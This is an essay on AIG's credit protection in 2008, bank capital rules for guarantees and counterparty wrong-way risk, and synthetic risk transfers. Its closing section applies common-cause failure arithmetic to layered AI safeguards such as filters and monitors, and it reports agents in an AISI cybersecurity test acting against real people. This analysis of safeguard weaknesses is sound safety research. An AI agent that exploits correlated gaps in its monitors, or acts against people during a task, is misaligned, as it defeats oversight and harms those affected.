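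These figures also give a rough estimate of what AIG's protection would have been worth without the government. The CDOs had lost $35 billion of their face value by November, and AIG had covered $18.5 billion of that, or 53 per cent, before it received any public money. A bank left with the CDOs and the collateral AIG had already posted would have had about $74 for every $100 of face value. It might have recovered more from AIG's bankruptcy, but the CDOs would probably have been worth less if AIG had failed. Even so, 53 per cent is far better than the 20 to 30 per cent that Merrill and UBS obtained from monolines, almost entirely because AIG had posted collateral.

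McDonald and Paulson estimate that the rescue was worth at least $17.7 billion to AIG's customers, which is the amount of collateral AIG posted on all its CDSs after 16 September. Some press reports put the payments to these customers at $62 billion, but that figure greatly overstates their gain because it includes collateral they already held and the price of securities they handed over.

### What a default would have cost

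AIG never defaulted on its CDSs, although people often say its protection failed. But it was about to default. On 16 September it had posted about two thirds of the collateral that buyers had called for, and it had no way to raise the rest.

If AIG had gone bankrupt that day, the buyers would have kept their collateral, because American bankruptcy law exempts derivatives from the rule that stops creditors from collecting. They would have had to claim the missing $11.4 billion alongside AIG's other unsecured creditors. Six banks accounted for $10 billion of it.

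| Bank | Collateral shortfall | Share of the bank's equity | Assets to sell to restore its ratio of equity to assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | $4.2 billion | 7.6% | $128 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | $2.5 billion | 5.4% | $59 billion |
| Merrill Lynch | $1.0 billion | 2.7% | $24 billion |
| UBS | $1.0 billion | 2.4% | $43 billion |
| DZ Bank | $0.7 billion | 7.0% | $47 billion |
| Rabobank | $0.6 billion | 1.3% | $12 billion |

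Every bank in the table would have lost less than a tenth of its equity, even if it had recovered nothing from the bankruptcy. A loss of that size is serious, but a bank can normally survive it. This assumes that the banks had valued the CDOs correctly and that the downgrade had already removed the remaining thresholds.

McDonald and Paulson warn that the comparison with equity may be too reassuring. The last column of the table shows one reason. Société Générale had about $30 of assets for each dollar of equity, so if it lost 7.6 per cent of its equity, it would have had to sell 7.6 per cent of its assets to restore that ratio. Together, the six banks would have had to sell $312 billion of assets to restore their ratios after $10 billion of losses. Sales on that scale would have pushed prices down and caused losses at other banks, which might have sold in turn. The banks could instead have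 raised capital or operated for a time with less equity relative to their assets, but both were difficult in September 2008.

The banks would also have lost their hedges. A buyer left holding a CDO worth $45 could have lost that $45 too, and could hardly have bought new protection. Anyone who could wait did well, since Maiden Lane III eventually made money on the CDOs, but a bank short of capital might have had to sell sooner. Banks would have lost the protection they had bought for capital relief as well, though European regulators could have temporarily relaxed their capital rules.

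Nobody outside AIG knew which banks stood to lose, or how much. On the evening of 12 September, Hayley Boesky of the New York Fed passed on what hedge funds were telling her: "Every bank and dealer has exposure to them." Lenders who believed that had reason to stop lending to all the banks, including those AIG owed nothing. Seeing the shortfalls in the table might have calmed them, but AIG did not name its customers until March 2009. The Fed had resisted disclosure, arguing that it could destabilise the markets. Barofsky found no sign that the disclosure had done so.

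AIG also owed money to creditors other than the CDS buyers. Baxter listed about $20 billion of commercial paper (short-term debt), much of it held by money market funds, and more than $10 billion that state and local governments had lent AIG. Lehman had only about $5 billion of commercial paper outstanding, yet losses on it had set off a run on money market funds. Baxter was defending his employer's decision, but the comparison with Lehman is still a good argument for rescuing AIG, and a stronger one than the CDS losses.

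The Congressional Oversight Panel rejected the claim that officials faced a "binary choice" between letting AIG fail and paying everyone, including the CDS buyers, in full. It argued that they could have sought private help earlier, or lent to AIG on condition that it negotiate discounts. The Panel said that by paying in full, the government had turned risky derivative bets into guaranteed debts.

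### Goldman's protection against AIG

Goldman Sachs maintained that an AIG default would have cost it almost nothing, because it had bought protection against AIG itself. It told The New York Times that, at the time of the rescue, AIG had protected $20 billion of CDOs for Goldman and owed it about $10 billion because the CDOs had fallen in value. Goldman said it held $7.5 billion of collateral and had hedged the remaining $2.5 billion, mainly with CDSs on AIG bought from other financial institutions. It had spent more than $100 million on these hedges.

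A CDS on AIG would have suited this purpose well. Suppose AIG had gone bankrupt and its unsecured creditors had received 40 cents on the dollar. Goldman would have recovered $1 billion of its missing $2.5 billion from AIG, and CDSs on $2.5 billion of AIG's debt would have paid the other $1.5 billion.

The sellers were the weak point. Goldman gave Senator Charles Grassley a list of them after he raised the possibility of a subpoena, and he released it in July 2010. ProgramBusiness' *Documents Show That an AIG Failure Would Have Cost Goldman Sachs* reports the largest amounts.

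| Seller | Cover on AIG sold to Goldman |
|---|---|
| Citigroup | $402 million |
| Credit Suisse | $310 million |
| Morgan Stanley | $243 million |
| Funds overseen by Pimco | $223 million |
| JPMorgan Chase | $216 million |
| Lehman Brothers | $175 million |

The list contained almost 90 institutions and $1.7 billion of cover. The six sellers in the table had sold about nine tenths of the total, although Goldman described the sellers as diversified. Lehman was already bankrupt on the date of the list, and Citigroup later received the largest government bailout of any American bank, according to Business Standard's *Goldman relied on Citi, Lehman for AIG protection*. Goldman had bought protection against AIG from banks that AIG's failure would have weakened, so its attempt to escape one wrong-way risk exposed it to another.

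Goldman answered that its sellers posted collateral every day, so it "already had the money" if one of them failed. This collateral protects Goldman well if a seller fails on an ordinary day, but less fully if one fails on the day AIG defaults. Suppose a CDS on $100 of AIG's debt is worth $30 on Monday, because investors fear a default, and the seller has posted $30. If AIG defaults on Tuesday and its debt falls to 40 cents on the dollar, the seller owes $60 and Goldman holds only half of it. The remaining $30 depends on the seller surviving the same shock.

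RealClearMarkets' *The AIG-Goldman Bailout Mystery Continues* (2010) repeats The New York Times's estimate that Goldman could have lost between $577 million and $2.5 billion. The lower figure, 1.3 per cent of Goldman's equity, is exactly the cover from Citigroup plus the cover from Lehman, so it appears to be the loss if neither had paid and Goldman had held no collateral from them. The upper figure is roughly the loss if the entire second layer had been worthless.

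*Some Backup For Goldman On AIG* (2010), a column reprinted by RealClearMarkets, defends Goldman. Besides the $1.7 billion of CDSs, Goldman had other bets against AIG worth more than $600 million, which brought the total close to its exposure. On the day of the rescue, Brian Peters, an official at the New York Fed, told Timothy Geithner, its president, that Goldman was "roughly flat". In what he called a crude estimate, Peters put Goldman's worst-case loss at $6 billion, or about 13 per cent of its equity, if AIG's failure damaged markets generally.

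In a passage of its audit that Goldman Sachs has published on its website, Barofsky's office raised further doubts about Goldman's position as of November 2008. Goldman held $8.4 billion of collateral against the $13.9 billion of cover that Maiden Lane III later ended. For the rest, it counted on $1.2 billion from its hedges and $4.3 billion from the CDOs. It would have recovered the full amount only if it could have sold the CDOs for $4.3 billion after AIG had failed. Goldman replied that its valuation already allowed for a poor market and the chance of AIG's failure, but conceded that it would have borne any further fall in price.

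Goldman made some of its trades with AIG for its own account, although it had usually presented itself as an intermediary that bought cover from AIG to match what it had sold to clients. The inquiry commission found that Goldman received $3.4 billion from AIG on CDSs in 2008, of which $2.9 billion related to trades on Goldman's own account. ProgramBusiness' *FCIC* (2011) reports that the rescue made $1.9 billion of the $3.4 billion possible.

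The evidence supports Goldman's claim that its direct loss would have been small for a firm of its size. Even if its whole second layer had failed, it would have lost about 5 per cent of its equity. But the second layer was least reliable in the general collapse that Peters tried to model, and Goldman said that everyone benefited from the rescue.

### Was AIG insolvent or only short of cash?

AIG's executives believed that the securities they had insured were sound but that nobody would pay a fair price for them at the time. Cassano, who ran the CDS unit, often called the CDOs "money good", meaning that they would pay in full whatever their market price. On this view, AIG was illiquid because it could not turn good assets into cash quickly enough. If the CDOs were in fact going to suffer heavy losses, AIG may have been insolvent, with debts greater than the fair value of its assets.

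Maiden Lane III later made a profit on the CDOs, but this is weak support for Cassano, because it had paid only 47 per cent of their face value and AIG had promised its customers 100 per cent. It bought the CDOs for $29.3 billion, collected $17.1 billion in interest and principal, and sold what remained for $22.6 billion, a return of about 35 per cent. The Adirondack CDO shows how a buyer could profit from securities that were far from money good. Maiden Lane III paid $82 million for notes in one tranche with a face value of $141 million. By July 2012 it had received $49 million of principal and $3 million of interest. It sold the rest for about $57 million, only 62 per cent of the remaining face value, and still gained $27 million overall.

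McDonald and Paulson therefore looked at write-downs, which record principal that investors will not get back. By October 2014, 59 per cent of the Maiden Lane III securities they could trace had been written down at least in part, and the write-downs totalled 12 per cent of original face value. These losses are enough to reject the claim that the CDOs were money good. Further losses were possible, because about a third of the principal was still outstanding and senior tranches lose money last.

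The same figures also partly support the view that AIG was short of cash. A loss of 12 per cent on the $78 billion of CDOs it had protected would be about $9 billion. Buyers had called for $33.9 billion in collateral, and AIG had $96 billion of equity at the end of 2007. AIG might have survived the CDSs if it had only had to pay for principal as investors lost it. But a wider study by Larry Cordell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia found average write-downs of 26 per cent on super-senior tranches from 2004 and 44 per cent on those from 2005. At those rates AIG would have lost between $20 billion and $34 billion, and the collateral calls would look much less excessive.

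AIG lost $99 billion in 2008, slightly more than its equity at the start of the year, and McDonald and Paulson take this as a reason to doubt that AIG's only problem was a shortage of cash. The loss is weaker evidence about AIG's condition on the day of the rescue, because about $61 billion of it came after September. AIG lost about $13 billion in the first half of the year and $25 billion in the third quarter. Staff told the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee at the time that AIG had a liquidity crisis but that it was unclear whether the company was also insolvent.

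McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG had both problems, and the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger conclusion. Prices in 2008 reflected many possible futures, and what actually happened included a huge government effort to support the mortgage market. AIG's customers could have lost their protection either way. Their collateral calls fell due within days, and AIG would have defaulted on them even if every CDO had later paid in full.

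## How bank rules counted the protection before 2008, and what changed

A bank that counted cover from AIG or a monoline at full value was relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The insured tranche will almost never lose money.
2. The seller has a rating of AAA or AA, so it will almost never fail.
3. The bank can read the two ratings separately, because the tranche and the seller have nothing to do with each other.
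4. If prices or ratings change, the seller's collateral will cover the difference.

If all four are true, the bank loses money only when two rare, unrelated events happen together, so it can safely ignore the danger. Bankers seldom had to state this argument because the capital rules of the time were based on much the same reasoning.

### Which premises failed

Write-downs on mortgage CDOs reached even their super-senior tranches. But the first premise held for other assets, such as the corporate loans and prime mortgages on which AIG lost almost nothing.

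In May 2007 Gibson warned against reading a tranche's rating like a company's. On a European index of 125 companies, the tranches covering losses from 9 to 12 per cent and from 12 to 22 per cent were both rated AAA, although the second cannot lose anything until the first has lost everything. He had earlier calculated that, in a recession, a middle-ranking CDO tranche could have eight times the expected losses of a portfolio of corporate bonds. He took some comfort from CDOs having already been through the downturn of 2001 and 2002. But CDOs backed by mortgage bonds and similar securities were fairly new, and they made up 60 per cent of those issued in 2006.

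Even when the tranche will almost never lose money, that does little to support the argument, because it doesn't show whether the seller would pay if a loss came.

The premise about the seller's rating was true at the time of most trades, since all the monolines except ACA were rated AAA when the banks bought protection from them. But the banks treated a general rating as a forecast of how the company would do in a mortgage collapse.

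The most damaging mistake was the belief that the tranche's rating and the protection seller's rating could be assessed separately. If that had been true, the other mistakes would have mattered much less, because a seller with no mortgage business could have paid even after the tranche collapsed. FSA and Assured, the two AAA insurers with hardly any mortgage CDOs, stayed sound.

Official statistics would have been little help to a bank trying to find out how much other protection a seller had sold. Kiff, Elliott and colleagues (2009), in *Credit Derivatives*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, noted that insurers looked like marginal participants in the official surveys, which left out the large volumes of CDO protection sold by AIG, MBIA and Ambac. According to one survey that Gibson used, dealers had bought a total of $211 billion of protection from insurers and financial guarantors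 as of December 2006. A year later, AIG's contracts alone covered $527 billion.

Collateral was common, but many of the contracts where it mattered most had none. Gibson cited an industry survey in which dealers held collateral against 63 per cent of their exposure on credit derivatives. From this he roughly estimated that dealers had about $7 billion of unsecured exposure on CDO and index tranches. ISDA later counted charges on monoline cover that were nearly eight times as large, though the two figures measure different things and Gibson said that actual losses could be larger. Much of the difference arose because the monolines owed more as CDO prices fell, and most of them posted no collateral. AIG did post collateral until it ran short of cash.

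### The seller's risk weight in place of the asset's

Bank regulators set capital requirements by giving each asset a risk weight. Under Basel II, which the Basel Committee published in 2004, a loan to a company with no credit rating had a weight of 100 per cent, and the bank needed capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted amount. A $100 million loan therefore required $8 million of capital.

If an eligible seller guaranteed the loan, the bank replaced the borrower's risk weight with the seller's. A highly rated insurer could have a weight of 20 per cent, so the required capital became $100 million × 20 per cent × 8 per cent, or $1.6 million, which was four fifths less than without the guarantee. The Committee's 1988 accord had also used this method, according to the BIS text of Basel II.

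The rules required the guarantee to be direct, explicit, irrevocable and unconditional, and the contract could not let the seller cancel because the borrower had weakened. Merrill's contracts with XL show the limits of such tests, because Merrill won in court and still settled for a fifth of what it was owed.

The rules relied mainly on the seller's rating to judge whether it would have the money to pay. Banks and governments qualified if they had a lower risk weight than the borrower, and other sellers qualified if they were rated A− or better. ACA would have qualified until the day Standard & Poor's cut its rating from A to CCC.

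Basel II had a test for joint failure, but only for collateral. A borrower's credit quality and the value of its collateral could not have "a material positive correlation", so a company could not secure a loan with its own bonds. The paragraphs on guarantees and credit derivatives had no such test. Supervisors could demand more capital from a bank that managed its risk concentrations badly, but only if they noticed the problem.

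Substitution is less naive than it looks, because a bank with a guaranteed loan loses money only if both the borrower and the seller fail. The loan can therefore never be riskier than a loan of the same size made directly to the seller, even if the seller fails every time the borrower does. In 2003, the banks' trade bodies had complained that the method was too harsh because it gave no credit for the fact that both parties had to fail.

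But the method works only if the seller's risk weight is accurate. The monolines' ratings were too high, partly because the agencies had also underestimated how many CDOs could fail together. And $1.6 million of capital on $100 million is reasonable for one of many highly rated borrowers that seldom fail at the same time, but far too little when a bank has billions of dollars of protection from a few monolines that one event can ruin.

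Substitution also worked perversely for CDO tranches. Basel II's standard weight was 20 per cent for both a AAA tranche and a AAA company, so a monoline's guarantee did not reduce a bank's required capital at first. If the rating agencies then cut the tranche to BB, its own weight rose to 350 per cent. A $100 million tranche would then have required $28 million of capital without a guarantee, but still only $1.6 million with one from a AAA monoline.

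The guarantee therefore counted for more under the rules as the tranche deteriorated and the monoline's debts grew. If the rating agencies then cut the monoline below A−, it no longer qualified as a seller, and the bank needed the full $28 million at once. The bank would probably have had to raise that money during a mortgage collapse, when other banks were also trying to raise capital.

### A charge for a weakening seller

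These rules were mainly for assets that banks meant to keep. For a CDS, banks also had to hold capital against the chance that the seller would default. They did not have to hold any against the loss they would record if the seller merely became less likely to pay, which is how most of the monoline charges began.

The Basel Committee (2011) stated that roughly two thirds of the losses attributed to counterparty risk in the crisis were CVA losses and about one third came from actual defaults. ISDA's count of the monoline charges broadly supports this. But the distinction depends partly on timing. If a bank writes down a claim on a monoline by three quarters and then accepts a quarter of it in a settlement, the whole loss appears as CVA, even though the bank has permanently lost the money.

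BIS's *Basel III*, the revised rules of December 2010, added a capital charge for this risk. Take a CDS with seven years to run, on which the seller already owes the bank $30 million. The bank adds $5 million for possible growth in the claim and holds no collateral. For a single seller and no hedges, the standard formula reduces to:

CVA charge = 2.33 × weight for the seller's rating × years remaining × discounted exposure

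The weight is 0.7 per cent for a seller rated AAA and 2 per cent for one rated BB. The figure 2.33 sets the charge at a loss that, under the model, the bank would exceed in only one year out of a hundred. Discounting reduces the $35 million exposure to about $29.5 million.

| Seller's rating | Charge for default | Added charge for CVA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | $0.6 million | $3.4 million | $3.9 million |
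| BB | $2.8 million | $9.6 million | $12.4 million |

(The AAA figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The new charge increases the capital sevenfold for the AAA seller, but it would still have been too small for a monoline. In June 2008 Merrill was deducting 68 per cent of what its monolines owed on super-senior CDOs. On a $30 million claim, that deduction would be about $20 million.

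One reason is that the charge left out wrong-way risk. Banks with permission to use their own models had to calculate how much they would lose if sellers' credit spreads widened, but the rules restricted the calculation to those spreads, leaving out changes in the value of the protected asset. Like the standard CVA sum, the formula also multiplied the chance of default by the ordinary expected exposure, which treats the two as independent.

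The Committee has since widened the charge. *Counterparty credit risk in Basel III*, a BIS summary of the rules, describes CVA risk as covering "other market risk factors" as well as credit spreads. The calculation can now include growth in the bank's claim on the seller, but the bank still has to estimate how closely that growth follows the seller's decline.

The standard formula also lowered the charge for banks that spread their cover over several sellers, and in effect assumed a correlation of 25 per cent between any two sellers' credit spreads. If a bank divided the same $35 million exposure equally among seven AAA monolines, the CVA charge fell by 40 per cent, from $3.4 million to $2 million. The lower charge is sensible if the sellers are in unrelated businesses, but splitting the cover does little to reduce the risk if they have all insured mortgage CDOs.

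Banks could reduce the charge further by buying a CDS on the seller, as Goldman Sachs did with AIG. The formula subtracted this hedge from the exposure regardless of who sold it. A bank had to calculate its exposure to the second seller separately, but that calculation did not account for the risk that both sellers would fail together.

### What Basel III did about joint failure

Basel III handled specific wrong-way risk more directly, at least where the seller and the issuer of the protected debt were legally linked. Suppose a bank buys a CDS from a parent company on bonds issued by that company's subsidiary. The bonds are now worth $70 million, and creditors would recover $20 million if the subsidiary were liquidated. The bank must assume this liquidation and count the $50 million fall in the bonds' value as its exposure to the parent. Banks that use their own models must also assume that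 they will recover nothing from the parent.

This rule replaces an average exposure with the exposure in the event the protection is meant to cover. It would have been a good rule for protection from the bond insurers, but it would not have applied to most of the old contracts, because the insurer had no legal link to the issuer of the insured debt.

To address general wrong-way risk, Basel III required banks to run stress tests to identify market factors that would weaken a seller while increasing its debts, and to report the results to senior managers. Banks that used their own models also had to calculate their exposures twice, once with current data and once with data from a period when their counterparties' credit spreads had been under stress, and hold capital against the larger result.

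The comparison covered the whole portfolio, not each seller. Stressed data make most exposures larger, whether or not a seller is likely to fail when it owes more. Banks then multiply their exposures by a factor called alpha, normally 1.4, partly to allow for wrong-way risk. In the example with the $50 million loss, the correct figure was 40 times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

A change to the formula for loans and guarantees came closer to using a conditional failure rate. For banks that estimate default probabilities themselves, the formula converts a company's chance of defaulting in an average year into its chance of defaulting in an economy so bad that it occurs once in a thousand years. For a very safe company, a 0.03 per cent chance of default becomes 1.4 per cent. Basel III increased the assumed correlation by a quarter for large financial firms, which raises the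 1.4 per cent to 1.9 per cent and the required capital by about a third.

The correlation is higher because financial firms fail together more often than other companies do. But the formula models the risk with a single economy-wide factor and takes no account of what a particular seller has insured. A chance of 1.9 per cent is hard to reconcile with an industry in which most of the companies went out of business after one mortgage collapse. Regulated insurers were also exempt from the increase unless they had at least $100 billion of assets, and a monoline's guarantees did not count as assets.

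### Daily margin

Capital absorbs losses after a seller fails. Daily margin is meant to limit what the seller owes before that happens, by having the two sides of a derivative contract transfer collateral each day as its price moves. The buyer can still lose money if the contract gains more value between the seller's last payment and the day the buyer can replace it. To cover this gap, the parties may also post initial margin, an extra amount provided at the start of the contract. Since 2016, regulators in the main financial centres have phased in requirements for both kinds of margin for large users of swaps that do not go through a clearing house.

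Basel III required banks to assume a gap of at least ten business days between a counterparty's last collateral payment and the replacement of its contracts. The minimum was ten days for most derivatives and 20 for contracts that would be hard to replace in a stressed market. A bank had to double the minimum if it had recently had more than two long disputes over collateral with the counterparty. Such disputes can hold up collateral, as they did during Goldman's months of argument with AIG over prices. If typical price moves grow with the square root of time, as Basel's rule for scaling collateral assumes, the possible loss over 20 days is about 1.4 times the loss over ten, and the possible loss over 40 days is twice the loss over ten.

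The scaling works for a market that moves a little each day, but less well when the seller's failure moves prices, because much of the loss may come in the first hour.

ISDA favoured daily margin, but conceded that it "might still not have prevented the losses" on monoline cover. Suppose, for example, that a seller with $1 billion in cash and no other assets has protected $10 billion of CDOs. If the CDOs permanently lose 30 per cent of their value, the buyers have claims of $3 billion. They can collect only $1 billion in total, whether through daily margin before the seller fails or from its remaining assets afterwards. Daily margin affects when the seller fails and puts the buyers ahead of its other creditors, but it does not give the seller more money to pay them.

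Margin can also ruin a seller that would otherwise have paid. Suppose prices fall by 15 per cent, but the CDOs eventually lose only 5 per cent. The final claims are $500 million, which the seller could have paid in full from its $1 billion. But daily margin requires $1.5 billion within days, so the seller fails. The buyers keep the $1 billion, which exceeds their losses if they can hold the CDOs until prices recover. The seller's shareholders and lenders lose their company, and buyers who cannot wait must sell into a falling market.

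A serious objection to margin is that it turns credit risk into a sudden need for cash. ISDA itself wrote of a collateral call "that would sink a company". The objection is weaker against margin collected from the first day than against the rating triggers in AIG's contracts, because regular calls expose a weak seller early. But when prices fall suddenly, even a seller that has met every earlier call may run out of cash.

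Daily margin would have been hard to apply to policies written as insurance. ISDA pointed out in 2011 that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US reform law, did not regulate derivatives written by US insurance companies.

### Clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade, so the buyer has a claim on the clearing house instead of on the original seller. It collects margin from both sides every day. All its members also contribute to a default fund for losses that exceed a failed member's margin. Basel III encouraged banks to use clearing houses by exempting these trades from the CVA charge.

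Clearing makes it much easier to see how much protection one firm has sold. If every bank had cleared its contracts with AIG through the same clearing house, staff there could have seen AIG's whole position, which no single customer could see, and demanded more margin as it grew.

Clearing these contracts would have been difficult in practice, because a clearing house needs a reliable price every day. Kiff and colleagues describe made-to-order contracts, including CDSs on CDOs, as hard to value and difficult to trade. Only about 600 of the more than 2,000 companies and governments covered by CDSs had daily quotes. The contracts that ruined the sellers were therefore among the least suitable for clearing, and clearing simple CDSs would not have helped the banks that held the ruinous contracts.

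The clearing house also has wrong-way risk. When Kiff and colleagues wrote, about ten dealers handled 90 per cent of trading in CDSs, and CDSs on individual financial institutions made up about a quarter of the market after offsetting contracts were netted out. A clearing house for these contracts depends on large banks to fund protection against the failure of large banks.

Suppose a member has sold $1 billion of protection on other banks and posted $80 million of initial margin. The member fails, investors begin to doubt the other banks, and the protection gains $120 million in value before the clearing house can replace it. The margin covers the first $80 million. The other $40 million comes first from the failed member's contribution to the default fund, then from the clearing house and the surviving members, whose own credit has just weakened. The clearing house also needs those members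 to bid for the failed member's contracts.

Higher margin for protection on banks reduces the danger, and so does a larger default fund if the money is already paid in and safely invested. A promise from members to contribute more after a failure is weaker because the members, like the sellers of protection, may be unable to pay when the money is needed. Clearing also concentrates the risk, since a bank that once relied on several sellers now depends heavily on one clearinghouse, which a government would find very hard to let fail.

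### From legal links to economic ones

The Basel Committee's newer rules on guarantees come closer to addressing what went wrong with the monolines. The committee's *Standardised approach*, in the version that takes effect in November 2028, extends the old test for collateral to every method of reducing credit risk. The borrower's credit quality must not have a material positive correlation with the protection, whether that is a pledge of bonds or a guarantee. The chapter also bars banks from counting resecuritisations, such as CDOs built from mortgage bonds, as collateral.

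On a strict reading, a bank could no longer get any capital relief by insuring one more CDO with a monoline that already covered tens of billions of dollars of them. But the test sets no threshold for a "material" correlation. It is also all or nothing, so once a guarantee passes, the bank substitutes the seller's risk weight for the borrower's, as it did in 2004, even if the two would often fail together. A bank and its supervisor may therefore argue at length over whether a guarantee passes, with most of the capital depending on the answer.

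The Committee completed new guidelines on counterparty risk in December 2024, largely in response to the collapse of Archegos. In its current text, the Committee asks banks to look at economic links as well as legal ones.

The Committee's guidelines have less force than its capital standards. Members commit to putting the standards into national rules, but each supervisor decides how to apply the guidelines. A bank that discovers a strong economic link may set a lower limit on its trades with the seller or demand more collateral, but its minimum capital does not automatically change.

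### Synthetic risk transfers

Banks still buy credit protection to reduce the capital they must hold, and they now buy it mostly from investment funds. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps a pool of loans on its books and pays investors to cover some of the losses. Banks have used these deals on more than $1 trillion of assets since 2016, according to *Recycling Risk*, an IMF paper by Cortes, Fernandez Dionis and colleagues (2025).

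In a synthetic risk transfer, the funds typically cover the early losses and the bank keeps the senior part. This is nearly the reverse of AIG's arrangement, in which the bank kept the early losses. Without protection, a bank with $1 billion of loans weighted at 100 per cent needs $80 million of capital. If a fund covers the first $80 million of losses and the senior part is weighted at 20 per cent, the bank needs about $15 million.

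The funds also usually pay in advance. The fund in this example would give the bank $80 million at the start, and the bank would later return whatever the losses had not used up. Because the bank already holds the money, the protection works even if the fund fails. Paying in advance is the simplest way to remove wrong-way risk, but AIG and the monolines could not have afforded it on the amounts they insured.

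The risk can return if a bank lends the fund the money. Suppose the fund borrows $50 million of its $80 million, and the loans in the pool lose $60 million. The bank that holds the loans keeps $60 million of the fund's cash and returns $20 million. The fund owes its lender $50 million, so if it has no other assets, the lender loses $30 million.

If another bank lent to the fund, half of the loss has returned to the banking system. If the bank that bought the protection made the loan, it has in effect financed its own insurance. The protection contract has paid in full, but the bank still has wrong-way risk in its loan to the fund, which a different department may hold.

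Supervisors have become more concerned as the market has grown. In November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) warned that euro area banks were increasingly relying on investors outside the banking system for protection on about €630 billion of loans (Jakubowski, 2026, *ECB warns of growing risks from €630bn synthetic credit transfer market*). The ECB published an analysis of that reliance the same day (Storz, 2026, *Bank reliance on credit protection providers via synthetic risk transfers*). The €630 billion is the amount of the loans, and the investors would owe far less if they had covered only the early losses.

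Buttle (2026), in *Securitisation exposures surge 80% at European banks as risk density falls*, reports that European banks' securitisation exposures rose by 80 per cent over four years, while the risk-weighted assets that determine their capital rose by 52 per cent. The average risk weight on these exposures fell by about 16 per cent. This would be expected if banks are keeping the safer, senior parts of more pools, so it is not evidence that the rules are too lax, but it makes the banks more dependent on the protection.

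Banks also have to renew the protection, which may run out before they have stopped lending to the same kinds of borrower. In a recession, investors may ask for a much higher fee or stay away. Without protection, the bank in the example would again need $80 million of capital for a similar pool of new loans. Protection would then be scarce when the bank most needed it, even though every fund had kept its promises. Cortes and colleagues list this rollover risk among the market's weaknesses, along with higher leverage in the financial system. They also warn that investors seeking high returns may weaken lending standards.

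A bank that has passed on its early losses may also have less reason to watch its borrowers closely. IACPM's *Synthetic, but how much risk transfer?*, a notice from an association of credit portfolio managers, describes a March 2026 ECB working paper that uses data on individual deals to study this and the banks' links with investors.

Official assessments so far are fairly reassuring. Cortes and colleagues think stricter rules and the market's modest size have contained the danger for now. A joint report by the ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, found that the wider links between banks and other financial firms were significant but did not pose "acute" risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU banks face hidden risks from non-bank funding ties, report warns*. These assessments are most convincing where funds have paid in cash and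 borrowed little, but a supervisor who looks only at the protection contract cannot tell how much a fund has borrowed, or from whom.

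## Do AI safeguards fail together, and when the danger is greatest?

AI developers also rely on protections that could fail when they matter most. Language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Many now work as agents, which use tools, write and run code, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers combine several safeguards because an agent may do something nobody asked for, and a user may ask a model for help with a crime.

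### Safeguards in layers

Safety training changes the model itself. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Filters are separate programs that check what a user sends to the model and what the model sends back, and block anything that looks dangerous. In monitoring, a second model reviews an agent's actions, and often the reasoning the agent writes as it works. Access limits restrict who can use a model and what the model can reach, such as the internet or a company's files.

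In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. It then applied two of these safeguards to its own work by tightening the agents' internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

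No developer can count on any one of these safeguards to work every time, so developers use several and hope that one will catch what another misses. This approach is called layered defence, or defence in depth. Safety researchers often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which an accident happens only if the holes line up.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows the attraction of combining safeguards. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all fail together only once in ten billion times. But if the ten always fail on the same occasions, the risk is 10 per cent, which is worse than with a single safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time.

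### Failing together, and failing as the danger grows

Safeguards can fail together, and they can also fail more often when the danger is greater. Suppose two filters always miss the same tenth of dangerous requests, however much harm each request would do. The second filter adds nothing, but the pair works equally well against mild and catastrophic requests. Now suppose a developer has only one filter, which misses 1 per cent of requests for something mildly harmful and half of the requests for something catastrophic. Only this single filter has wrong-way risk in the sense used for credit protection, because it is more likely to fail when the potential harm is greater.

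In 2008 a single mortgage collapse caused both problems. The monolines failed together, and they failed when they owed the most. With AI safeguards the two may have different causes, so it helps to keep them apart. The formula for the average loss on a counterparty does this if harm (H) takes the place of exposure:

E[H × 1(all safeguards fail)] = E[H] × P(all safeguards fail) + covariance

Safeguards that tend to fail together increase P(all safeguards fail). Safeguards that fail more often as the harm grows make the covariance positive.

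Suppose 99 per cent of dangerous events would each do 1 unit of harm and the other 1 per cent would each do 1,000, so the average harm is about 11 units. If the safeguards fail in 1 per cent of events regardless of severity, the average harm that gets through is 0.11 units per event. If they fail in 0.5 per cent of the mild events and half of the severe ones, their overall failure rate is still about 1 per cent, but the average rises to 5 units, roughly 45 times as much.

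### What a shared cause does to extra layers

Engineers have long had to estimate how often several protections will fail from one shared cause, a problem they call common-cause failure. One standard tool is a ratio called the beta factor, according to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of controls on AI agents.

Suppose each of n layers fails with probability p, and a share β of its failures comes from a cause that disables every layer at once. That cause strikes with probability βp. Each layer also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p, and the chance that all n do so at the same time is that probability multiplied by itself n times. The chance that every layer fails is therefore about:

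βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

(The sum counts the rare cases where both things happen twice, which makes no practical difference here.)

If three layers of safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. If a tenth of each layer's failures are shared by all three, that rises to about 1.07 per cent: 1 per cent from the shared failures and 0.07 per cent (0.09 cubed) from independent failures that coincide.

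| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

Adding layers cannot reduce the risk below βp, which is 1 per cent here. Once a developer has three layers, improving them would reduce the risk more than adding a fourth. Halving the shared portion of failures would reduce the risk from 1.07 to 0.59 per cent, and halving each layer's failure rate would reduce it to 0.51 per cent.

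The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and no developer can look up β for a set of AI safeguards. The formula is also crude, because a real shared cause might disable only two layers out of three. Still, even a modest amount of shared failure removes most of the benefit that independent layers would provide.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

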